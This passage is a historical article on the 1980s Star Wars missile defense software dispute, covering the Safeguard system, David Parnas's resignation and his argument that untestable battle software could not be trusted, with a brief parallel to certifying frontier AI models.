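# The missile defense software controversy and the certification of AI systems that cannot be fully tested

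## What missile defense software had to do

The missile defense software controversy was a dispute among American computer scientists, engineers and defense officials over whether anyone could trust the software that would run a national defense against nuclear missiles. The dispute peaked in 1985 and concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a research program on ballistic missile defense, meaning systems that destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. The program followed a speech by President Ronald Reagan in March 1983. Most of the argument was about the battle management software, which would combine sensor data, choose targets and assign weapons during an attack. Testing the whole system under the conditions in which it would be used would have required a nuclear war, so its first real use would also be its first realistic test. The computer scientist David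 Parnas concluded in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody could vouch for such a system, and he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel. Those who disagreed with him did so for differing reasons.

### Half an hour of flight

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about thirty minutes to reach the United States. The timings here come from an account of the flight for lay readers in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for battle management.

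During the boost phase, the rocket motors burn for several minutes, and the missile is large, fragile and so bright in the infrared that sensors can find it easily. When the motors stop, the missile releases a "bus" carrying about ten reentry vehicles, the shells that hold the warheads. The bus sends each one off on a slightly different path, and the panel expected future buses to release decoys as well. Hitting the missile or bus before this happens destroys about ten warheads and all their decoys at once. But a weapon can only reach a missile that early, wherever it is launched, if the weapon is already in orbit.

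The midcourse phase takes up most of the flight, with warheads and decoys coasting through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow it, a light decoy follows the same kind of path as a heavy warhead, so the defense has to tell them apart by subtler signs. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, which separates them, but by then as little as 40 seconds may remain. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may have almost no midcourse phase.

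Planners wanted at least one layer of defense for each phase, with its own sensors and weapons, and software to join the layers together.

### What the programs had to do in that time

Congress asked its own technical advisers whether such software was feasible. Their review, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), describes the software's work step by step in a hypothetical battle. Infrared telescopes on high satellites detect exhaust plumes, and the software opens a track file for each one to separate moving missiles from the fixed background and from clouds. Two satellites may detect the same missile, so the computers compare the satellites' data and give the missile a single number to avoid counting it twice. The programs then estimate what sort of attack is under way, work out which interceptors are in range or soon will be, and check whether they have authority to fire.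 In the example, that authority was written into the software beforehand. If three or more missiles rise within a minute, the computers launch interceptors on detecting the fourth.

The software then picks targets, assigning interceptors 7888 and 7930 to booster 754. It sends the flight plan to the satellite that carries the interceptors and orders a check of them. After launch, it transmits steering corrections. It then has to determine whether the shot destroyed the booster and, if so, remove it from the target list. If it gets this wrong, the defense will either waste a second shot on wreckage or leave a live missile alone.

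The same cycle repeats in midcourse, where there might be hundreds of thousands of decoys, and again in the terminal phase. The phases overlap because missiles are launched at different times, so the computers handling one phase must pass their tracks to the computers handling the next while both are busy. They must also defend the satellites against attack.

A calculation in the same review illustrates how much the choice of targets matters. Suppose 2,000 warheads are falling on 1,000 sites, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 sites and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. Half of the lightly attacked sites survive (250), as does one in eight of the others (about 62), because all three warheads must be stopped (½ × ½ × ½), for a total of 312. If the software instead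 covers the 500 lightly attacked sites first and uses the remaining 500 interceptors to defend heavily attacked sites with three each, it saves 500 + 166, or 666, more than twice as many with the same hardware. But this plan works only if the software can determine where each warhead is going and which objects are warheads, and decoys could undermine it by drawing interceptors away.

People would only set the level of alert and decide whether to activate the system; the computers would then choose the weapons and the targets. At a symposium in April 1984, Donald Latham, the Pentagon official in charge of command, control, communications and intelligence, said that a boost-phase defense had to start within two or three minutes of launch and must not shoot at a friendly rocket (*Fast Track For C3I*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984). The United States already had to observe and assess some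 500 launches a year by the world's militaries and space agencies.

Latham, who did not oppose the program, also saw the testing problem. He said that firing one interceptor at one missile would be "meaningless" and asked how anyone was to conduct "a many-on-many test".

Battle management software caused more concern than the rest of the software because it had no backup. If the programs in one type of sensor failed, another type might make up for the loss, and the battle management software was supposed to arrange this. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no way to compensate if the battle management software itself failed.

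### Reagan's request and the Fletcher study

The political demand came before any design. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 23, 1983), Reagan called on the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete". He said the task might not be finished by the end of the century and that there would be failures and setbacks. He ordered only an effort to define a long-term research and development program, with the ultimate goal of eliminating the threat from strategic nuclear missiles.

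A study team under James C. Fletcher, a former head of NASA, began work shortly afterwards. According to the official *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study*, the team was to identify the most promising approaches and describe a technically feasible research program. The Defense Department ran the resulting program through the new Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), within the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

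Fletcher's team devoted a volume, dated October 1983, to battle management, communications and data processing. Its first conclusion was that specifying, writing, testing and maintaining the battle management software would be a task that "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty any that has yet been accomplished", in civil or military work. The warning about software therefore came from the program's founding technical study, two years before the public dispute, and did not originate with the program's opponents. The team still recommended going ahead with research.

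Estimates of the software's size varied widely. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 master's thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain, gives 10 million lines of code as the estimate at the time of the Fletcher study and says that some analysts later put it above 40 million. Both figures are best taken as rough, because Adams does not make clear who first made them. For comparison, the Office of Technology Assessment put the larger military systems of the day at up to 3 million lines. It found estimates for SDI battle management that ranged from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems. Barry Boehm, who devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, told the office that the figures he knew could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

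Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since a long program can be simple and a short one very difficult. The same review discusses a more worrying conjecture by the computer scientist Jim Horning, that each tenfold increase in size seems to bring out a new set of problems. If Horning was right, the builders could not have learned from experience with 3 million lines what would go wrong at 30 million.

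### Why passing a test proves so little

A computer can only follow the instructions in its program. When something happens that the programmers did not foresee, it still follows them, and the result may be harmless or disastrous. Programmers also misunderstand the problem, or understand it but write the solution incorrectly. An engineer can replace a worn bearing with a sound one of the same design, but a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault and will fail again in the same circumstances. Programmers have to change the instructions to repair it, and Adams cites analysts who put the chance of introducing a new error while removing an old one at 5 to 50 percent.

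Developers therefore run the program on chosen inputs, look for failures, fix what they find and run it again. They cannot try every possible input, even for a simple program. The computer scientist John Shore calculated that checking every addition of two numbers on an eight-digit pocket calculator, at one trial a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. His figure can be reconstructed from the number of possible pairs. Each number has about 200 million possible values, counting positive and negative, so there are about 40 million billion pairs, and a year has about 32 million seconds. A machine a million times faster would still need more than a thousand years.

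So tests of a serious program cover only a sample of its possible inputs. Developers choose scenarios they expect to be typical and observe how the program behaves. A good result is evidence about those scenarios, and about others to the extent that they are similar, but two inputs that look nearly alike can send a program down different branches. This is why Edsger Dijkstra, another computer scientist, remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

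Sampling works fairly well when the sample comes from the conditions of use. Avionics developers test a new program by having a test pilot fly a real aircraft through set maneuvers. For missile defense, the conditions of use were a mass launch, nuclear explosions in the background, and an enemy using tricks it had kept secret. Engineers could simulate all of that, but the simulator would also be a large program that needed checking against real-world data, and the Office of Technology Assessment found it hard to see where that data would come from.

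### Correct, reliable, trustworthy

These words mean different things in this dispute, though they are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. Much of the disagreement depends on which meaning a speaker has in mind.

Software is correct if it meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Testing can reveal errors but cannot establish correctness. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, can do so in principle, but as of 1987 only a few substantial programs had been formally verified. Even a perfect proof does not show that the specification describes the right behavior. Nobody had written a specification for SDI, and the system's purpose was unsettled. A system to protect cities would have different requirements from one to protect missile silos. The requirements also depended on Soviet planners, because the program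 had to deal with whatever decoys and tactics they chose.

Reliability is about how often a system fails. Engineers usually express it as the mean time between failures, which suits equipment that people can repair or replace but is a poor measure for a half-hour battle. The average also treats all failures alike, even though a shutdown of the whole defense is more serious than losing track of one decoy.

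Trustworthiness is the probability that the software contains no error that would make the system fail catastrophically. The Office of Technology Assessment defined catastrophic failure, admittedly arbitrarily, as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance. By that definition, a defense built to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. A program might watch the sky for ten years without a fault, then seize up when the number of objects passed a limit that no exercise had ever reached. It would be worthless despite its superb reliability record. A program that loses track of an object every hour but recovers within a second might deserve far more trust. Both sides accepted that SDI software would contain errors, so counting them could not settle the argument.

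Trustworthiness can be expressed as a limit on the chance that an unacceptable flaw survives the tests, such as 1 in 1,000. To establish that limit, testers would have to know which inputs and internal states the program could meet, so that they could sample them at random, and they would have to recognize a catastrophic result. Both requirements depend on a good understanding of the attack. The measure was new in 1988, and nobody had yet published data to support it.

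Certification is a recorded judgment, by someone entitled to make it, that a system is fit for a stated use. It may draw on a proof or a test result, but it is distinct from both. The military's acceptance test is a modest example, in which the buyer and developer agree on a trial in advance and the buyer takes delivery if the software passes. A certifier can also rely on a system's years of service, or on a design simple enough to inspect. A missile shield would have no such service record before the first attack it had to stop.

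The same question now arises for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Developers test them before release on a small sample of the requests and situations they will encounter. Nobody can safely act out some of the most feared failures from start to finish, such as a model giving effective help with a biological weapon. Someone still has to judge whether the model is fit to release.

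## Safeguard and the software warnings of 1969

American officials first had to make that kind of judgment about missile defense in 1969, when President Richard Nixon asked Congress to pay for a system called Safeguard. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, led the development. The interceptors did well in trials over the Pacific, but the system never faced a real attack. It went into full operation in 1975, and Congress voted to close it almost at once.

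### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Safeguard began as Sentinel, which Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced in September 1967 as a thin anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defense against the few simple missiles that planners expected China to build. McNamara thought a defense against the Soviet Union would be futile. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, attributes the decision largely to President Johnson's fear that Republicans would accuse him of an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. Ten of the fifteen planned sites were in major urban areas, and people there objected to having nuclear warheads nearby.

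Nixon's administration halted Sentinel in February 1969 and announced Safeguard five weeks later. The new plan called for up to twelve sites, the first two beside Minuteman missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. These missiles were part of the US retaliatory force. The main purpose changed from protecting cities against China to protecting silos against the Soviet Union, but the equipment stayed almost the same.

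At each silo field, a long-range radar would detect incoming missiles and pass their tracks to the Missile Site Radar, which would guide two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan was to destroy warheads above the atmosphere. The faster Sprint was to destroy them inside it, after the air had stripped away the light decoys. Computers would control both radars and plan the intercepts.

From March 1969, congressional committees heard from outside scientists as well as Pentagon experts. All the former presidential science advisers opposed the system. Critics said a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere could blind the radars for tens of seconds, and an attacker could add decoys faster than the defender could learn to recognize them. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the design was sound in principle but not yet needed. He replied that Sprint could work at altitudes below 30 miles, where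 radar blackout was not a serious problem.

The testing problem also came up, usually in a sentence or two. Time's *Nation*, a mid-1969 primer on the dispute, mentioned that nobody could ever try the computers under conditions like those of a nuclear attack. Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, asked senators how laymen were to decide when the experts disagreed. He said that one would normally test the system under operating conditions, but that this was impossible here (*Chayes Testifies ABM System Is Pig in Poke*).

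Computer specialists gave the software problem more attention. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had become a leading figure in computing research, wrote a chapter for a critical book that Chayes edited with Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. Other specialists campaigned as Computer Professionals Against the ABM. Critics could also point out that far simpler systems had failed at first, so a catastrophic failure of Safeguard seemed quite likely.

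When the former astronaut John Glenn called the ABM a false hope because no one knew whether it worked, Nixon asked, "did he know the first space shot would absolutely work?" That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but NASA had flown the Mercury capsule without a man in it before it put Glenn in orbit, and the Army could not run an equivalent test for a nuclear war. On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote saved it.

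### Meeting the specification

Some of the strongest doubts about Safeguard came from the people building it. In April 1970, as Spinardi found in Nixon's archives, Bell Laboratories told the White House that the system would meet its technical specifications but that its contribution to military missions would be "very slight". By one Army estimate, the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. A large part of the problem was the Missile Site Radar, inherited from Sentinel. Each site had only one, which could be defended against a handful of Chinese missiles, but if the Soviets destroyed it, the silos would be unprotected.

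The builders expected the system to be correct but still thought it was a poor way to do its main job, a problem that debugging could not have fixed.

In June 1970 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that a panel of scientists had found that the equipment would do what the department wanted. The panel's report was confidential, so senators were asked to rely on his account without reading it. Two of the panel's members, the physicists Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, then wrote to the subcommittee's chairman that the panel had taken no such position. The Pentagon released the report in July. It included the view that a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman could be devised, and it showed no consensus on defending the population against China.

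### How Bell Laboratories developed the software

Safeguard's real-time programs contained 735,000 instructions, according to *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975), including 300,000 in the application programs for the center that managed the battle and guided the interceptors. Support programs such as compilers and simulators added 580,000 statements, and installation and maintenance programs added 830,000 instructions. The total was more than two million, excluding several hundred thousand written for special tests and simulations. The work took 90 months from the first Sentinel requirements.

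Spinardi puts the cost of the whole system at over $30 billion in 2010 dollars. The software's share of that is hard to determine. Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach*, part of the company's history of the project, reports that the main software subcontract had reached over $130 million by October 1974, with up to about 800 people. IBM did much of this work. Bell's supervisors rated the work every month, and the ratings determined the fee, because nobody could define in advance a measurable goal for the finished programs.

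Engineers wrote the requirements first and used a formal process to control later changes. Programmers divided the software into tasks, which were short routines that the operating system ran in order of priority. They checked each task separately on commercial computers. Separate teams then combined the tasks at a center in Madison, New Jersey, which had the same kind of computers as the sites. When a version worked there, they repeated the tests in North Dakota.

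For a mock attack, one part of the site's computer generated false radar echoes and special hardware fed them into the radar's receiver, so the defense programs processed them like real ones. This let the Army exercise the site for as long as it was in service. But Bell spent too little on checking the simulated attacks and discovered rather late that they could not accurately reproduce a few important situations, including groups of objects too close together for the long-range radar to separate. A rushed program of modifications followed.

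Most of the development time and money went into testing, and Bell Laboratories reported that the project could never run all the tests worth running. The long-range radar, which had no prototype, had the worst software problems. Its developers did not clearly see what was wrong with the requirements until the final phase.

### Seventy missions in the Pacific

The other radar did have a prototype, on Meck Island in Kwajalein Atoll, where Safeguard's crews tracked real long-range missiles and fired interceptors at some of them. *Safeguard System Evaluation*, the chapter on testing in Bell's 1975 history, lists 70 missions from 1970 onward, of which 12 failed. Targets caused four of the failures, Sprint missiles three, Spartan missiles three and data processing hardware one. In the remaining failure, the system misclassified a target. Over its whole test program, Sprint succeeded in 32 of 34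 planned intercepts, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC* history pages.

This is a good record for 1970s rocketry, and the software did especially well. Safeguard itself caused eight failures in the 66 missions where the target worked properly, or about one in eight. Seven of those eight missions succeeded on a second attempt, but a defense under attack would not get a second attempt.

The larger difficulty is how little the island resembled the system that the Army would have used in a war:

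| | Meck Island trials | North Dakota site |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in the main computer | 3 | 10 |
| Faces on the Missile Site Radar | 2 | 4 |
| Long-range radar | none | 1 |
| Interceptors | launch cells for 4 Sprints and 2 Spartans, plus a small remote station | 70 Sprints and 30 Spartans |
| Battle planning programs | none | installed |

The Meck system had no battle planning programs because the test planners could not afford many targets and could not set off nuclear explosions. Bell therefore studied these programs by simulation and never tested them live, though they were the part of the software most like what SDI would later need.

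Bell's engineers checked their simulations against live missions. They predicted each mission's result beforehand, then tried to reproduce the flight on the computer from the recorded data, and corrected the model if they could not. The first six Spartan missions revealed significant errors in how the model represented the missile's performance. After the corrections, it predicted later missions adequately. The trials also showed that when a missile's spent fuel tank breaks up on reentry, it fills the radar's view with debris, so the engineers had to redesign the tracking of warheads.

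When the engineers had live data to check their simulations against, they repeatedly found errors, which is how simulation ought to work. They had no live attack data for nuclear effects, heavy traffic or battle planning, so similar errors could have remained in those models. The tests in Madison could show that the programs agreed with the simulated war, but not that a real war would resemble it.

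Some tests that were possible did not happen either. In 1972 Bell substantially rewrote the system's response to overload, which determines what the programs give up first when there are more objects than they can handle. According to *Safeguard System Evaluation*, the schedule did not allow full testing, and the response went into the software as "an untested capability". The original plan had about 12 basic tests of the linked sites, followed by 25 harder ones that would have pushed the traffic well into overload. In the spring of 1973, after an arms treaty had left the system with less purpose, the plan was cut to eight basic tests at normal traffic levels, which became the basis for government acceptance. Bell and the Army agreed beforehand on pass marks that a properly working system should meet on a single run.

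### Four months of full operation

According to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*, the Army command's account, the North Dakota site reached full operation on September 28, 1975, three days ahead of a date set years before. Running it took 450 soldiers, 170 Army civilians and 1,300 contractors. On October 2 the House of Representatives voted to deactivate it. The Senate followed in November, and the mission formally ended on February 10, 1976. Only the long-range radar stayed in use.

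As far as the record shows, Safeguard closed for reasons unrelated to software. The ABM Treaty of 1972 and a 1974 protocol had limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one site each, and the Pentagon itself testified that a Soviet attack could overwhelm the American one. Even committed supporters found the expense hard to defend.

Officials would cite Safeguard as a precedent during the SDI dispute, and it did show that software on this scale could be built, contrary to what opponents had argued in 1969. Bell Laboratories, which built the system, reported that it had met the schedule and specifications and kept costs under control. Bell was assessing its own work, but the Army's account agrees on schedule and performance, and nothing in the trials contradicts Bell's account.

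Safeguard's months of service did not settle the objection about the first battle. No attack came during that time, so the service could not have exposed a fault that only a large attack would trigger. The system may well have worked in an attack, but its record provides no basis for estimating the probability.

### Why the physicists were heard

In *Arguments that Count*, the historian Rebecca Slayton argues that such a basic objection had so little influence in 1969 because scientific advisers had no accepted way to analyze the risks of computing. They had known since the 1950s that missile defense would depend on fast computers, but they studied the radars and missiles, which they could analyze with physics. Slayton calls the knowledge and mathematical rules that a profession brings to a new problem its "disciplinary repertoire", which computing acquired only later.

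In the 1969 debate, Foster calculated that 420 Soviet missiles with three warheads each could destroy about 95 percent of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. George Rathjens, a former arms control official, thought that a quarter of the force would survive at worst. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that Rathjens had overestimated the silos' resistance to blast by two-thirds and had assumed warheads that were too small. Laymen could not judge this dispute, but experts could identify which numbers they disagreed with. Nobody could calculate in a similar way the chance that a program would fail in its first battle.

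The programmers had no mathematical model to support their warnings. People easily dismissed the warnings as pessimism, Slayton said in a talk that Kanakia reported in *Who Speaks for Science?* By the 1980s computer scientists had mathematical models of complex systems, more standing as scientists, and seats on Pentagon panels, and Parnas's resignation from one of those panels made the front page of the New York Times. These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the panel seats made computer scientists' warnings more credible.

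Slayton's own research also suggests a limit to what the new science achieved, since computer scientists gained a hearing well before they had an agreed method of calculation. Her article *Speaking as scientists* describes physicists in the Star Wars debate finding some agreement around natural laws, while computing professionals stayed divided between theory and practice. As late as 1988, no published data supported the measure of trustworthiness that Congress's advisers favored.

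Reviewers mostly liked Slayton's book. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, called it informative and original, and pointed out that members of both professions disagreed among themselves about missile defense. Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, found the idea of a disciplinary repertoire useful but expected some readers to think it controversial. He regretted that Slayton left out funding and lobbying and used only American sources, since British computer professionals had made the same case in the 1980s.

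The omission of lobbying seems the more serious one for 1969. Nixon personally lobbied senators, and when his science adviser passed on the view that Safeguard "can't really do the job", he dismissed it. The physicists had calculations and still lost, though by only one vote. A lack of calculations may explain why few people discussed the software, but better calculations probably would not have changed the decision.

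## David Parnas's case against the Star Wars software

By 1985 computer scientists could object to a missile defense from inside the program, which they could not do in 1969. In May of that year SDIO invited David Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which had to identify the computing problems to be solved before the defense could work. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987), a German article on why he would not work on SDI, Parnas recalled officials telling him that the program was a way out of the arms race. He resigned from the panel on June 28.

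### A weapons programmer resigns

Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, an American citizen with secret clearances, and an electrical engineer by training. Programmers knew him for the principle of information hiding, which he first set out in 1971. Decades later, he explained to the computer scientist Peter Denning that if a fact is likely to change, only a small, clearly identified part of the software should depend on it, so that the rest stays correct when the fact changes.

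Parnas also knew military software at first hand. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer design. He thought it was inept, and he said in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with Peace Magazine, that it took several years to persuade senior officers that the project was a waste of money. In 1977 Navy managers gave him the harder job of rewriting a program for the A-7 fighter-bomber using the methods that academics recommended, so that the Navy could compare the two versions. Everyone expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

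This background made him hard to dismiss. He had worked on weapons for over a decade and said he had no general objection to them. The A-7's navigation and weapon delivery program was also similar to the software SDI needed, though much smaller, since it had to read sensors, meet deadlines and direct weapons at targets. Parnas knew that engineers got such programs working through flight tests and a great many repairs.

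Parnas sent his resignation letter to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management. He wrote that scientists had a duty to tell the president that "we have no technological magic that will accomplish that", as Mohr reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) for the New York Times. Parnas also refused any more of the panel's $1,000-a-day fee. He could not in good conscience accept "further payment for useless effort", according to a September 1985 Time Out interview that its writer later reposted in *Star Wars to Our Wars* (2007).

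The letter came with 17 pages containing eight short essays, seven of them about software. In the eighth, Parnas attacked an argument he had heard from colleagues, that the program deserved funding because it would pay for good research even if the shield was impossible. He complained that nobody on the panel had built battle management software and that every member stood to profit if the program continued.

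### Why a program is unlike a bridge

People expect a finished bridge to be sound but a finished program to have bugs. Parnas thought that poor training contributed to the bugs, but that their main cause was mathematical and would not go away as technology improved.

A bridge is a continuous system, which means that small changes in the input always produce correspondingly small changes in the output. If a 20-ton truck bends the deck by a centimeter, a slightly heavier truck will bend it by slightly more. As long as engineers keep every part within its normal operating range, they can calculate how the bridge will behave, and they can use a few tests at different loads to predict its behavior at the loads in between.

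Software is a discrete system, which moves between separate states. If a program treats everything above a certain speed as a missile, it can respond completely differently to two objects whose speeds are almost the same, so testing it on one does not show how it will respond to the other.

Some discrete systems are still easy to trust. Those built before digital computers had so few states that engineers could test every one. Computer hardware has far more states, but it consists largely of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Software also has too many states to test one by one, but it lacks the repeating pattern that would let testers skip most of the work. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of them, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

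Parnas had spent years teaching programmers to divide software into small modules and analyze each one thoroughly, but the modules can still interact in surprising ways. Programmers can also replace continuous mathematics with logic, which can handle sudden jumps, but the logical expressions describing a program were often harder to understand than the program.

All of this applies equally to payroll software, so it is not enough by itself to rule out a missile shield. Parnas explained that people get by with software because programming is a craft of trial and error. Developers spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. They release it when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers will accept, and users find the rest. People mostly rely on software that others have already used and repaired. Parnas argued that this process could not take place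 for SDI.

### Six features of the battle management system

In the central essay Parnas listed six features of the software and drew an inference from each.

1. Nobody can be certain before the battle how the targets and decoys will behave. Programmers must assume something about them to decide how to recognize a target, how often to sample a sensor and how to filter out noise. If they assume wrongly, or the enemy changes its missiles on the day, Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".
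2. Nobody can predict which computers, sensors, weapons and communication links will survive. Parnas had seen software cope with damage only where experience showed which failures were likely, where failures were rare and independent (one did not make another more likely), where the system had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought battle management met none of these conditions.
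3. A realistic test is impossible before the system's first use. Parnas said that no large software system had ever gone into service without one. In military aircraft, even a minor change required ground tests and then flight tests close to battle conditions, and bugs still appeared in combat.
4. The battle will be too short for anyone to repair the program. Programmers often fix military software in the field. The Navy flew them out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers.
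5. The deadlines are rigid but the load is unknown. Much of the work consists of routines that repeat at fixed intervals, and more targets mean more routines. Suppose, for illustration, that updating one track takes a millisecond and each track needs ten updates a second. One processor can then follow 100 objects, and with one more something will be late. Designers often build a schedule for the worst case into the program, but here the enemy decides what the worst case is.
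6. The software has to join many sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and engineers will go on changing these after deployment. In Parnas's experience, the difficulty grew with the size of the system, the number of parts that people could modify separately and the number of connections between them.

Other systems had some of these features too. Bowyer's *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002), a guide for teaching the controversy to students, compares SDI with five other systems on six sources of difficulty: real-time deadlines, raw sensor data that the software has to turn into identified objects, uncontrolled conditions for the sensors, an adversary trying to fool the system, starting conditions that the adversary controls, and coordinated computing in many places. Only SDI has all six. A chess program has only the adversary, and the space shuttle has three of the six. A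 fighter jet, the kind of system Parnas had worked on for eight years, comes closest to SDI, with four and part of a fifth.

Martin Moore, who had written most of the central computer's software for destroying errant missiles launched from Cape Canaveral, objected to the claim about testing. Peter Neumann published Moore's letter, along with others on SDI, in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an email digest. Moore pointed out that nobody could fully test his system either, since that would mean blowing up a missile just for the test. Failing to destroy a stray missile could kill thousands of people, and destroying a space shuttle by mistake was equally unthinkable. He still judged the risk of failure acceptably low.

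Moore's example shows that people can sometimes trust a system without a full test. But his team knew which rocket was on the pad and where it was supposed to go, and the rocket was not carrying decoys. The lack of a full test is a much more serious problem when the conditions of use are also unknown.

### Better methods, AI and proof

Parnas had made his name by improving programming methods, but he did not expect such methods to solve SDI's software problems. Most programmers worked out each step the computer had to take, in order. This becomes hopeless when many computers act at once, because there is no single sequence to follow. Academics instead proposed writing down the complete requirements, dividing the program into modules by information hiding, and specifying each module exactly before writing any code.

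The A-7 project had shown that a team could take those steps for military software, but not yet that the resulting code was reliable or would fit the aircraft's limits on memory and time. Every step also depended on having built something similar before. The team struggled, for example, to design a module that would hide the choice of mathematical model for the earth's shape, because nobody had designed one like it. SDI's builders would have no comparable experience. Safeguard was the nearest precedent, but its engineers had never tried its battle planning programs against live targets. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system himself, even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

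Some people in the program hoped artificial intelligence would help. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that AI systems would write the software because a human programmer could not, and that the debugging "would have to be AI too". Parnas had seen outstanding programs do things that once required human intelligence, but their developers had studied each problem by ordinary scientific methods, and he found no general technique in their work that SDI could use.

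Parnas distrusted rule-based programs, in which developers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and encode them. The rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, so the developers add another whenever a case goes wrong and end up with a program whose behavior is hard to predict. The usual success story was a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. For SDI there might not be experts to consult, since he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

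Frontier models learn from data instead of following rules that experts dictate, so this criticism does not apply to them directly. Parnas thinks the conclusion still applies. In an interview 33 years after the SDI dispute, Denning asked him to compare the claims made for missile defense with current claims about AI. Parnas said that both fields "will produce systems that cannot be trusted", citing exaggerated claims, overly optimistic predictions and a lack of precise definitions. Those are good grounds for suspicion, but they are much weaker than his 1985 argument.

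Automatic programming was an older hope that a person would write the specification and the computer would write the program. Parnas traced it to a paper from the 1940s, in which the automatic part was punching the right holes in a paper tape. He thought people had used the phrase ever since for any programming language a little more advanced than the one they had. AI systems can now write programs from plain descriptions, which goes well beyond what he expected. He also argued that a machine that turns specifications into programs is no help if nobody can write a specification they trust, an objection that depends less on the state of the tools.

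Some of Parnas's other objections to formal verification were bound to become outdated. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. Long proofs that only their author reads are likely to contain mistakes. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that proof relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions, whereas SDI had to keep working with part of its equipment destroyed. Verification has advanced a great deal since then. But Parnas also saw no way to prove that a specification for SDI described the right behavior.

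### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Parnas defended his position in a public debate at MIT in 1985, and Bowyer reconstructed the argument from his presentation there. It has three premises:

1. Nobody can know the specification with any confidence, because it depends on what an intelligent adversary does.
2. Nobody can test the software realistically, because that would require sensor data from an attack whose form is unknown.
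3. During an attack there would be no time to repair and reinstall failing software.

Therefore, nobody could build SDI software and confidently expect it to work correctly the first time it was needed.

Parnas's argument does not mention the number of lines of code, although newspapers and officials talked about it constantly. He said in the debate that his argument did not depend on it, so the very uncertain estimates of the software's size do not affect his case.

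Parnas suggested that people would need to be as confident in a missile shield as they are that their car will start when they turn the key. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, even though cars sometimes fail to start. Drivers are confident because the same car started yesterday and millions of similar cars started this morning, and a missile shield would have no such history.

The argument also needs a premise that Bowyer leaves out, that nothing other than testing can make people confident in a system. Someone might trust an untested system because of a proof, a very simple design, or long experience with similar systems. Parnas defends the premise in his essays on methods, AI, automatic programming and proof. These essays are the most vulnerable part of his case, because he had to rule out every alternative to testing, while his opponents needed only one that worked. The panel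 he had left went on to look for one in the system's architecture.

Bowyer also offers a single-premise version of the argument, which is that nobody can know whether they have written the desired system because the specification is inherently unknown. He thinks this settles the matter for many people. The argument seems too strong, however, because it would also condemn the software in fighter jets, which faces enemies with unknown equipment and tactics. Air forces trust that software, within limits, because they can test it in flight and fix it if it performs badly in the first week of a war.

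None of the premises seems sufficient alone. Moore's system at Cape Canaveral had no full test, and the Apollo engineers had to write software for landing on the moon without many earlier landings to learn from. When people cited Apollo as a precedent, Parnas answered in the Time Out interview that engineers could predict how the moon would behave and "there were no decoy moons to confuse us".

Not knowing how an enemy would attack matters most to Parnas's argument because it also makes simulation unreliable. If the people who write the simulated attack make the same wrong guess about the enemy as the people who write the defense, the defense will pass. In a later dispute that illustrates the problem, the engineer Nira Schwartz accused the contractor TRW of overstating how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. By Bowyer's account, a team that examined the charge reported that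 the programs worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

Ignorance about an attack also comes in degrees. Bowyer expects most people who accept the argument in the case of a massive Soviet attack to think that a defense against a handful of simple missiles might be possible. If the argument held purely in principle, the size of the attack should make no difference. He suggests that people can imagine a small defense with enough spare capacity to work despite some failures. Extra interceptors can indeed make up for misses, but they would not help much if every one of them aimed at a decoy.

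### "It will fail" and "we can never know that it works"

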